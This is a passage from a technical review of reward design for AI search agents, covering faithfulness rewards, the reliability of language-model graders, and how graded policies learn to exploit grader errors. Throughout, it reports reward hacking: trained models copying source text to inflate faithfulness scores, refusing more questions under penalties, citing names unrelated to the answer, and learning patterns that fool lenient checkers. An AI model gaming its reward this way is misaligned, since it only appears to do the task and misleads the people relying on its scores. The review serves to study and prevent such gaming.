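An agent that answers only when it is likely to be right can still be right for bad reasons. It may guess, or remember the answer and ignore the pages it retrieved. It may also surround a correct answer with made-up statements, which a reward for the final answer alone doesn't penalize. Supporters of faithfulness rewards therefore want a grader to check the agent's claims against its sources. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, describes an analysis in which the cited sources did not support one in nine claims.

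Checking a claim against its source needs no reference answer, and a fairly small model can do it because it is given both texts. However, the check measures agreement with the source, not truth. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a system that screens for breaches of environmental law, warns that a report can cite a wrongly retrieved condition and still count as faithful.

### Faithfulness at each step of a search

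*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu et al., 2025) measures faithfulness at three points in a search agent's rollout. Think-search faithfulness means the agent's reasoning justifies its next query. Information-think faithfulness means the reasoning after a search uses the retrieved passages without contradicting them or adding unsupported claims. Think-answer faithfulness means the last reasoning step supports the final answer.

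Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the first two. For the third, a program checked whether the answer appeared in the reasoning just before it. The table shows the results on HotpotQA for four 7-billion-parameter agents, all trained on outcome rewards.

| Agent | Exact match | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
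| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

The agents are about equally accurate, but their information-think scores range from 0.16 to 0.59. After a search, the agent with the format reward often wrote only that it needed to find something out, then searched again. It tended to repeat this until it reached the search limit and had to answer without further reasoning. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the answer conflicts with the evidence. The agent may have used a passage without writing about it, although a user couldn't tell this from the reasoning.

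Xu and colleagues then added faithfulness to Search-R1's reward. They call the method VERITAS:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × information-think + 0.02 × think-answer

VERITAS leaves think-search faithfulness out of the reward to save time, on the grounds that all the agents already scored high on it. This is true of Search-R1, the agent it trained, but not of DeSA. The small weights on the other two faithfulness scores keep accuracy the largest part of the reward. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a wrong answer that is completely faithful earns 0.07, while a right answer that is unfaithful earns 1. The weights also stay small in training because VERITAS uses PPO, which avoids GRPO's rescaling.

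Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to grade information-think faithfulness because calling Claude for every rollout would have cost too much. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained the Qwen model on 24,000 of them. It agreed with Claude on about 90% of the remaining 3,000. One of the researchers judged 50 examples by hand and agreed with the Qwen model on 92% of them.

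Rewarding faithfulness from the start slightly lowered accuracy, so the final version rewards only exact match for the first pass through the data and then phases in the other reward terms. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training reward | Exact match | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Exact match and think-answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
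| Exact match and information-think | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| All three | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

With all three terms in the reward, information-think faithfulness rose by 14% relative to Search-R1 and think-answer faithfulness by 7.7%. The think-answer term seems unnecessary, since the agent did equally well without it. The same small grader scored information-think faithfulness in both training and testing, so some of that gain could come from the agent learning what this grader scores highly.

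Xu and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to more correct answers, but the results for individual benchmarks don't support this well. On Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple questions, information-think faithfulness rose from 0.762 to 0.929, while exact match rose only from 0.482 to 0.484. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match rose from 0.381 to 0.419, although information-think faithfulness hardly changed. Think-answer faithfulness did rise there, from 0.644 to 0.867, so the agent may have improved because its answers matched its own reasoning more often. It is safer to conclude only that a small faithfulness reward did not reduce accuracy.

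### From cited pages to the answer

VERITAS doesn't check whether the agent found evidence for every part of a question. An agent could follow two clues out of ten, find a plausible name and reason faithfully about the few pages it read. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) addresses this with citation-aware rubric rewards. Before training, a language model turns each question into criteria by splitting it into single facts, with blanks for the people, works or places the agent has to find.

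For the question of who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*, the criteria could be that actor A won an Oscar for *The Revenant*, that A starred in film B, that B came out in 1997, and that C directed B. The reward then takes three steps:

1. A grader, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads the agent's final response and looks for a name for each blank. Any criterion with an unfilled blank fails. The names don't have to be the right ones at this stage.
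2. A program collects what the agent saw of the pages it cites, up to a limit of 20 pages so that the agent can't gain by citing everything. The grader decides whether this text fully supports each filled-in criterion.
3. A program links each supported criterion to the names in it. Starting from the final answer, it follows the links and counts only the criteria it can reach.

Suppose the agent answers "James Cameron" and names both Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic*. Its cited pages support three of the four criteria, but no page shows that DiCaprio starred in *Titanic*. Without that link, the program can connect Cameron to *Titanic* and its release date, but not to DiCaprio's Oscar. The rollout therefore satisfies two of the four criteria and scores 0.5.

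The full method, C-GRPO, pays for citations only if the final answer is right:

reward for a right answer = 0.7 + 0.3 × (share of criteria satisfied / highest share in the group)

A wrong answer earns 0. If another rollout satisfied all four criteria, the Cameron rollout earns 0.85. The effect of that lower reward depends on the rest of the group. In a group of eight where four rollouts are wrong, two earn 1, and two earn 0.85, training reinforces all four correct answers. The two well-cited ones get an advantage of +1.15 and the other two get +0.83. If all eight are right and half earn 0.85, those four get −1, so on easy questions training pushes the agent away from correct answers with gaps in their evidence.

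Zhang and colleagues trained agents with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 questions, with a context limit of 64,000 tokens. They tested the agents at that limit and at twice that limit. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, as graded by a GPT-5 model.

| Training | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
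| GRPO, right or wrong | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| E-GRPO | 28.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

With the longer limit, ordinary GRPO left both agents slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. Their transcripts suggest this was because they had learned to answer from the last few clues in a question without checking the others. This saves room when the limit is tight but fails on harder questions. Under C-GRPO, the number of searches and page visits dropped at first and then kept rising.

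The agents also supported more of what they wrote, though the improvement was modest. The BrowseComp questions that the 30-billion-parameter agents could all solve had an average of 10.1 criteria each. The C-GRPO agent connected an average of 5.2 of these to its answer, compared with 4.0 under GRPO and 4.5 before reinforcement learning. It still left about half the criteria without a complete chain of cited evidence.

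Removing the connection step lowered the smaller agent's average from 36.6 to 31.9, because the agent learned to satisfy individual criteria with names unrelated to its answer. Rewarding criteria on wrong answers as well as right ones lowered it more, to 27.1, which is below ordinary GRPO, because well-cited wrong answers got positive advantages whenever a group contained few right ones. This is evidence against the kind of partial credit that E-GRPO gives.

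Researchers checked DeepSeek's verdicts by hand and agreed with 97.7% of those on names and 95.1% of those on support. The check covered only ten rollouts, all from an agent that had not yet trained against these verdicts.

### Checking every claim or only the most doubtful one

Rubrics, including those drawn from the question, miss invented details that none of their criteria mention. Checking each claim in the answer catches these details. FactScore, a widely used measure, splits a text into individual claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Its score is the share of claims that are correct.

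Checking claims this way is expensive for long answers, and rewarding only the share of claims that are true favours caution. An answer with one safe fact scores 1, while an answer with nineteen true facts and one false one scores 0.95. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Learning to Reason for Factuality* among the works in which rewarding precision alone led to shorter, less detailed answers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which trains customer-support agents with claim-level rewards, warns that an agent can lower its hallucination rate by answering less, asking more questions or handing the customer over. In earlier training runs, its agents nearly stopped consulting the company's knowledge base.

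*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of checking by training a critic, a second language model that picks the claim most likely to be false. FactScore checks only that claim. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is false, the writer gets 1 if it is true, and the other model gets 0. Both models then learn by direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. As the writer stops making one kind of error, the critic has to find another.

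A perfect critic would find any false claim, so the writer would get a reward of 1 only if every claim were true. This is a stricter standard than a high share of true claims. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being true, ten claims would all be true 60% of the time, but thirty claims only 21%. A writer free to choose its length could therefore increase its reward by making fewer claims. Wu and colleagues limited this by asking for biographies of exactly four or eight sentences, though the number of facts in each sentence can still vary.

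The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies of 50 people, which the models wrote from memory, without a search engine. The FactTune-FS method checks every claim.

| Model and training | True facts | False facts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 |
| Qwen3-8B, FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
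| Qwen3-4B, RLAC with a frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

For the larger model, RLAC needed 76,800 checks and FactTune-FS needed 438,949. RLAC was only slightly more accurate, and its biographies contained slightly fewer true facts. But both methods removed most of the false facts, and their biographies contained at least as many true facts as the untrained model's.

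The results with the frozen critic show why the share of true facts can mislead. With the smaller model, the frozen critic produced a higher share than the critic that also learned, but partly because the writer left out true facts. When the critic also learned, the writer added true facts and still removed more than half of the false ones. But training the critic can't make up for bad checks. When random verdicts replaced FactScore's, the share of true facts fell to 0.607, below that of the untrained model.

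An accurate checker can also be a poor reward. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four claim checkers as rewards for a medical search agent trained with GRPO. Whether the agent could learn from a checker depended on how widely the checker's scores varied during training, not on its accuracy on separate test examples. This is plausible because GRPO learns only from differences in reward among answers to the same question.

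### Copying as a route to high faithfulness

The main objection to faithfulness rewards is that the easiest way to agree with a source is to copy it. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer from supplied text, using measures of word overlap as the reward in place of the criteria of reference-free graders, which would have cost more to run. The models learned to copy the supplied text. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe, accuracy fell from 0.51 before training to an average of 0.21 after training with the study's own training program. A reference-free grader would still rate the copies as highly faithful.

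The 0.21 figure counts only answers that a model states itself. It is lower than the one in three expected from picking yes, no or maybe at random, which suggests that most of the loss comes from missing answers rather than wrong ones. Nagori likewise found that accuracy fell where copied text replaced the answer, while a model that answered first and copied afterwards kept its accuracy and only cluttered the response. Across twelve retrained models, more copying was associated with lower accuracy (correlation −0.74).

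Nagori found that a format penalty, a common remedy for gaming, made the copying worse. The copying rate reached 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 in runs with only a cleaning step. The usual measurements could also hide the copying. RAGAS, a popular set of reference-free measures, returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of answers from models that copied heavily, but for only 4% to 7% of the original model's answers. The average faithfulness score therefore leaves out many of the copies.

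The training reward in this experiment was a proxy for the grader. The result shows that copying scores well on word-overlap measures and would also score well with a grader, but a model trained on the grader's own verdicts might have learned a different way to score well. Pham and colleagues tested this more directly by using a 7-billion-parameter support checker as the reward. The checker read each sentence of an answer and estimated the probability that the supplied passages supported it. The reward was the share of supported sentences.

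This reward favours copying even if the checker makes no mistakes:

reward = support rate of written sentences + share copied × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of written sentences)

Human labelers found that, in an existing collection of answers, 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. At those rates, a model that writes every sentence itself would score about 0.88, one that copies half of them 0.93, and one that copies all of them 0.98. The table shows test results for Qwen3.5-9B after training, on long answers to ambiguous questions. Exact match checks whether each long answer contains the short reference answers.

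| Training | Faithfulness reward | Words copied | Answer length | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO without a drift penalty | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2 |

The drift penalty, which holds the model close to its original behaviour, stopped the rise in copying but more than doubled refusals. The copying penalty led the model to decline most questions. In both cases the reward still rose, because the model found another kind of sentence that the checker wouldn't reject.

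These results count most against training on faithfulness alone. VERITAS gives exact match far more weight than faithfulness, and C-GRPO gives a wrong answer no reward, however well the agent cites it. An agent that copied a passage instead of answering would lose nearly all its reward under either method. Copying is also harmless when a user wants an exact quotation. The problem is worst for long answers with no reference answer, where a faithfulness reward is most attractive because few other rewards are available.

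### Credit for sentences the model writes itself

Pham and colleagues propose to score each sentence separately and pay only for those that the model wrote itself. A sentence earns nothing if at least half its words belong to exact matches of five or more words with the passages. It also earns nothing if the checker would accept it on the basis of the question alone, like "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The remaining sentences earn credit according to p, the checker's estimated probability of support:

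credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, or 0 if p is below 0.5

A sentence with p = 0.6 earns 0.26, and one with p = 0.9 earns 0.85, so training favours sentences that the checker accepts with confidence.

The method, called Authored-Sentence Credit, also changes how GRPO makes comparisons. Ordinary GRPO gives each answer a single advantage. In a test on untrained models' answers, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences it acted on and 75.5% of the well-supported written ones. The new method compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group. If four of ten sentences earn full credit and six earn none, the four get an advantage of +1.22 and the six get −0.82, whichever answers they came from.

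Across four models and five sets of questions, the share of written sentences without support fell by a median of 38%, according to a grader not used in training. The number of supported written sentences rose by 46%. In a blind check of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, people found 24.8% of sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before. Two model graders rated the overall quality of the answers about the same as before training. They did not prefer any of the models trained with the other methods to the originals. A close paraphrase still counts as the model's own writing. All these models worked from supplied passages, so the results don't show how the reward would affect a search agent's choice of queries.

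The method discourages abstention because a refusal earns no credit. Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%, and the model answered some questions that its passages didn't cover. On those questions, a grader preferred the original model's refusal. Other faithfulness measures can also give honest answers lower scores. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a small pilot on questions that the available documents only partly cover. RAGAS gave all twenty responses less than full marks, including five that a person had judged free of unsupported claims. This may be because no document lists what it leaves out, so a sentence such as "the documents don't give the date" has no passage to support it.

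## How accurate model graders are

All of these proposals except string matching depend on a language model's verdicts. Researchers usually measure a grader's accuracy by having people grade the same answers and counting how often the verdicts agree. If nearly all the answers are right, even careless graders who accept everything will look accurate, so many studies also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. People also disagree with one another, so a grader's figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree on the same answers.

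### Short answers with a reference

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares string rules and model graders on answers that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three other systems gave to general-knowledge questions. The model grader was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with three different prompts. Two people checked 400 of the 998 answers by looking up the facts. Agreement between them, measured by kappa, was 0.74, and a third person settled their disagreements. They judged 272 answers right and 112 wrong, and set aside the rest as abstentions or undecidable. For scorers that give partial credit, the table shows the average credit they gave to wrong answers and withheld from right ones.

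| Scorer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Token F1 | 7% | 67% |
| Reference appears anywhere in the answer | 6% | 28% |
| Model, five-point scale | 7% | 16% |
| Model, score from 0 to 1 | 6% | 17% |
| Model, right or wrong | 3% | 20% |

In a pilot with two newer models, exact match did better but still rejected 42% of correct answers. The model grader was much better, but it still rejected one in five correct answers when it gave a plain verdict.

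Most of this disagreement comes from the reference answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled wrong in the dataset are factually right. Measured agreement is higher when people grade against the same reference as the model. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents' memory of long tasks, people read the reference answer before grading, and Qwen3-32B matched their verdicts on 92.7% of 300 answers. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 between individual model graders and people, close to the agreement between two people.

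*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found 88.3% agreement between the grader and human raters on answers to questions about statutes, where the two human raters had a kappa of 0.88. Its figures imply that the grader accepted about 3% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of right ones. Many of those rejections may be judgment calls, since the grader tended to reject accurate answers that were less specific than the reference.

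### Easy and hard cases

Graders rarely make mistakes when the answer is a paraphrase of the reference. On 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used to develop their method, a grader that marked each answer right or wrong accepted only 5 wrong answers but rejected 66 right ones, mostly where the reference was incomplete.

Graders are less reliable on partial answers. *AuthTrace* (2026) compared a Qwen grader with one person on 200 answers scored from 0 to 3, and most disagreements were about whether an incomplete answer deserved 1 or 2. When Feng and colleagues ran four earlier graders twice, verdicts such as "partial" and "cannot judge" changed most often between runs. Between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were right, so scoring that verdict as 0 in training would mostly penalize right answers.

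How to grade an answer that lists several candidates is a question of policy as much as accuracy. SimpleQA's grader marks such an answer wrong, while Feng and colleagues' method gives it a quarter of the credit. Neither rule is wrong, but the second creates a small incentive for an agent to list several candidates when it is unsure.

Dates and quantities need different tolerances. Gupta and Joshi describe a rule-based checker that accepts answers off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more. That tolerance may be harmless for a population but not for a serial number. A relative tolerance of 1% is reasonable for a distance, but it would accept 1953 for 1952, since they differ by 0.05%. A grader whose prompt allows "a small margin of error" has to identify which kind of number it is grading.

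Outdated references are the hardest to handle when the grader only compares answers with the reference, because the better answer is the one that doesn't match. Feng and colleagues' method, FactForm, gives the grader a second source of facts. A program searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the agent's answer can't influence the evidence. A model then condenses the results into a short note. An answer that matches the reference gets full credit unless it also contains a serious error. If it doesn't match, the grader checks it against the note, and relies on its own knowledge only when the note isn't enough to decide.

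FactForm rejected 8% of right answers, compared with 20% for the plain right-or-wrong prompt. But it gave wrong answers 7% credit on average, compared with 3%, and cost about four times as much. The plain prompt was more accurate on the pilot answers, whose references had fewer gaps. In GRPO training, all rollouts of a question could share one note, which would spread the cost of the search.

### Rubric criteria and support from a source

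On ordinary samples, graders checking rubric criteria agree with people a little less often than people agree with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two people agreed on 94.5% of 200 checks. The model Sabiá agreed with one of them on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%, and in most of its errors it gave credit that a person had refused. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tested whether chatbot responses broke particular rules, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% between people.

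Averages like these depend on how many of the criteria are easy. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 checks on which four graders had disagreed. The four graders then looked at each criterion again on its own, and the checks on which they all now agreed went into an easy set. Two stronger models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments for the remaining checks, and those on which the two models agreed went into a hard set. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a grader's accuracy on criteria that answers meet and its accuracy on criteria they don't, so guessing scores 50%.

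| Grader | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks and several of the training runs above rely on, was barely better than guessing on the hard set. o3 was the most accurate grader on that set, at 84.8%, but it had helped set the labels. People agreed with only 85.0% of a sample of 160 labels from both sets, so the labels are imperfect too. Qwen2.5-7B reached just 65.2% on the easy set, so a small grader chosen to save money may be inaccurate even on easy cases.

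Whole-answer scores can be much less reliable. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored a student policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. It gave an average of 1.44 for correctness, while people gave 1.24, and its agreement with them was low (kappa 0.14). In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), some graders named the key error in a student's proof but still gave too many points, apparently because the rest of the argument looked plausible.

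Faithfulness rewards need a grader to decide whether a source supports a text. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested language models on this task using 7,793 summaries of news articles. The models agreed with the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. People agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the task is uncertain. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, more than either agreed with people, so they probably share many errors.

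Graders can make the same mistakes, which limits the value of checking one against another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench criteria that a specialized grader had judged wrongly. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. A panel of graders therefore catches fewer errors than its size suggests, and the grader used for testing can repeat the mistakes of the one used in training even if it comes from another company.

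### Biases that a reference limits

Superficial features of an answer, such as its length, can influence the score more when the grader has no reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, cite earlier studies in which graders favoured longer answers, but don't say by how much. Length should matter less when the grader has a reference, because extra words don't make a wrong name match it. In long reports graded without a reference, length is harder to separate from quality, because a longer report often contains more information.

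Lee and colleagues also cite evidence that graders prefer confident answers without hedges, but again don't give the size of the effect. Gupta and Joshi report a broader measurement of the effect of style, for models that score individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the responses of a policy trained against one of these models, the policy lost 43% of its gain in reward. Giving the grader a reference answer doesn't remove the preference for confidence if the prompt demands it, as Wan and colleagues' prompt does with its rule against "I think".

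Graders also favour text from their own model family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that later research linked this to how familiar the text is to the grader, so the preference can extend to other models that write similarly. The effect seems limited when the grader has a reference answer. In the AMA-Bench check, GPT-5.2 graded its own answers and agreed with Qwen3-32B on 91.8% of them. GPT-5.4 agreed with Qwen3-32B on 92.8%, so any favouritism could have changed only a small share of the verdicts.

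Missing information can matter more than any of these preferences. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three graders look for unsupported claims with and without the source text. Balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive grader without the source did worse than the cheapest with it. In one example, an assistant answered that its passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The grader found nothing wrong until it saw the passages, one of which gave a price range. Similarly, a grader that can't see what the agent retrieved can reward it for abstaining even when the retrieved text contains the answer.

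A reference answer can't replace the source when many answers are acceptable. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision the grader had gained from seeing the article. The grader may have counted harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

*No Free Labels* (2025) found that graders without a reference answer agree with experts mainly on questions the graders can answer themselves. They can't answer many of the questions a search agent is given. They also miss more errors when the policy is stronger. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a grader without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's errors were more convincing.

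### Prompts and overruled references

Other errors remain or appear when the grader has a reference. Small changes to the prompt shift the balance between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Among the three prompts used with DeepSeek, it accepted less than half as many wrong answers with the right-or-wrong version as with the five-point version, but rejected more right ones. Changing the model while keeping the prompt fixed can also have odd effects. GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of answers under the three prompts, while DeepSeek scored nearly all of them.

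Graders sometimes disregard the reference because it conflicts with what they learned in training. Lee and colleagues measured this by replacing reference answers with wrong ones, then having 13 graders judge whether an answer matched the reference they were given. Half the answers matched, so guessing would score 50%. In the condition shown here, the replacement was an answer of the same type from another question.

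| Grader | SciQ, original reference | SciQ, replaced | PopQA, original reference | PopQA, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The losses were larger on SciQ, whose questions cover settled science, than on PopQA, whose questions are mostly about people. The typical error was to reject an answer that matched the replacement reference. When the replacement happened to match the grader's own answer, the problem nearly disappeared. A stricter prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B were much less affected, so the problem may be mostly gone in newer graders.

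The test is artificial, since few datasets contain references as obviously wrong as a stranger's name in place of a famous goalkeeper's. When a reference is wrong, as with "Kwaheri" for "Rafiki", a grader that overrules it gives the agent the correct reward. Overruling is more dangerous when the reference is right and the grader's knowledge is out of date. Lee and colleagues found smaller losses on fast-changing facts, perhaps because graders are less confident about them.

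### What errors do to the reward

Suppose a grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. An answer with probability p of being right earns 1 in two cases: it is right and the grader accepts it, or it is wrong and the grader accepts it anyway. Its expected reward is therefore:

(1 − b) × p + a × (1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b) × p

If abstaining earns r, and a + b is below 1, answering pays when:

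p > (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With r = 0.3 and a perfect grader, the agent should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 30%. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.2/0.85, or about 24%, so a lenient grader encourages guessing. A strict grader has the opposite effect. The table applies the same formula to measured error rates.

| Grader | a | b | Answer if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
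| Statute questions, *Beyond Case Law* | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Short answers, right-or-wrong prompt, Feng and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| The same short answers, exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 | never |
| Mathematics problems, model grader, Gupta and Joshi | 0.34 | 0.16 | always |

Under exact match, even an answer that is certainly right gets an average reward of 0.18, which is less than the 0.3 for abstaining. This fits the near-total abstention in TruthRL's run with string matching. The mathematics grader is so lenient that an answer that is certainly wrong gets an average of 0.34, so answering is always better than abstaining. A developer who sets r without measuring a and b could end up with an agent that almost always abstains or one that never does.

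The formula assumes the same error rates on every question, which is rarely true. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free grader that rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. If a were 0.1 for both groups, a reward of 0.3 for abstaining would set the threshold at 22% for the easiest quarter and 49% for the hardest. GRPO's rescaling can shift these thresholds further, as it does with penalties for wrong answers.

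### Random and systematic errors

The factor 1 − a − b also determines how fast the policy learns. On average, right answers earn 1 − b and wrong ones earn a, so the difference is 1 − a − b. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is this difference divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the rollouts are right, the gap falls from 2 with a perfect grader to about 1.7 when a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, so training still favours right answers, but a little less strongly.

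If 1 − a − b is zero, the reward carries no information and the policy drifts. If it is negative, training favours wrong answers. Rad and colleagues confirmed this boundary by randomly flipping rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code. Their theory predicts that as long as 1 − a − b is positive, errors delay learning without changing the final result. But training time is limited, so the delay can still lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that when 1 − a − b was 0.3, the model ended at 14.6 under noise with more false positives and 16.0 under noise with fewer, compared with 20.8 under accurate rewards.

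Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward, though how much depends on the model. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Random errors do limited damage because they affect all kinds of answers. An error that rewards a wrong name in one group is as likely to reward a different wrong name in the next, so the effects of these errors partly cancel while the effect of rewarding right answers accumulates. A systematic error rewards or punishes the same feature every time, so training can teach the model to produce or avoid that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems and a checker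 whose errors they controlled. When the checker rejected right answers that used a common equation layout, the model abandoned that layout and then learned almost as well as before. The model learned to answer in Chinese when the checker rejected right answers in English.

Systematic false negatives change how an agent writes, even when they barely reduce its accuracy. For example, a grader that rejects underspecified answers will train an agent to be specific, which many users would welcome. Systematic false positives are more dangerous, because the agent can earn the reward with wrong answers.

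Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a grader's accuracy on a fixed benchmark may not predict how useful it is in training. Accuracy is still a rough guide. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which graders with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. Above that level, more accuracy may help little. One grader was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but added only 0.8 points to the trained policy's score.

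### Graders that give everything the same score

A very lenient grader often gives every rollout in a group the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from that group. Suppose a policy is right half the time and each group has eight rollouts. A perfect grader gives all eight the same verdict in less than 1% of groups. A grader that accepts every right answer and 90% of wrong ones accepts 95% of rollouts, so it accepts all eight in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of groups.

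The share of wrong answers a checker accepts can also grow during training. In another of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, so the model soon learned to get close and had no incentive to be exact. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer and nearly all rollouts earned the full reward. Accuracy levelled off below the level reached with accurate rewards.

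Ratings on a scale can bunch together in the same way. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate single answers from 1 to 10 without a reference. Answers that GPT-4 preferred usually scored above 8, and those it rejected scored only slightly lower. The ratings were also unstable. Over ten attempts, even the most consistent graders gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

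This combination is worse for GRPO than a perfect tie. If seven rollouts get a 9 and an equally good one gets an 8 because of random variation in the grader's sampling, GRPO's rescaling pushes the policy away from that answer as strongly as if it had scored 1. Grading each answer several times and averaging the scores would make this less common, but Feng and colleagues point out that it wouldn't reduce the grader's systematic errors.

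## Whether agents learn to exploit a grader's mistakes

A systematic error in a grader harms training only once the policy starts writing answers that trigger it. Researchers can find such errors by having the grader score bad answers, but this doesn't show which errors, if any, a policy will learn to exploit during training.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

GRPO can reinforce a flawed pattern only if the policy sometimes writes it and the grader sometimes accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

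exposure = share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern × share of such answers that the grader accepts

In their experiments, the policy wrote 256 answers at each training step. At the start of training, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and gets past the grader half the time would earn about five rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of answers but gets past the grader 90% of the time would earn less than one. The policy should therefore learn the more common pattern sooner, even though the rarer one exploits a worse flaw in the grader.

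Lyu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each of seven graders compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were actually correct. They also tracked 14 known patterns that include no real work on the problem, from nearly empty answers to bare claims of being correct.

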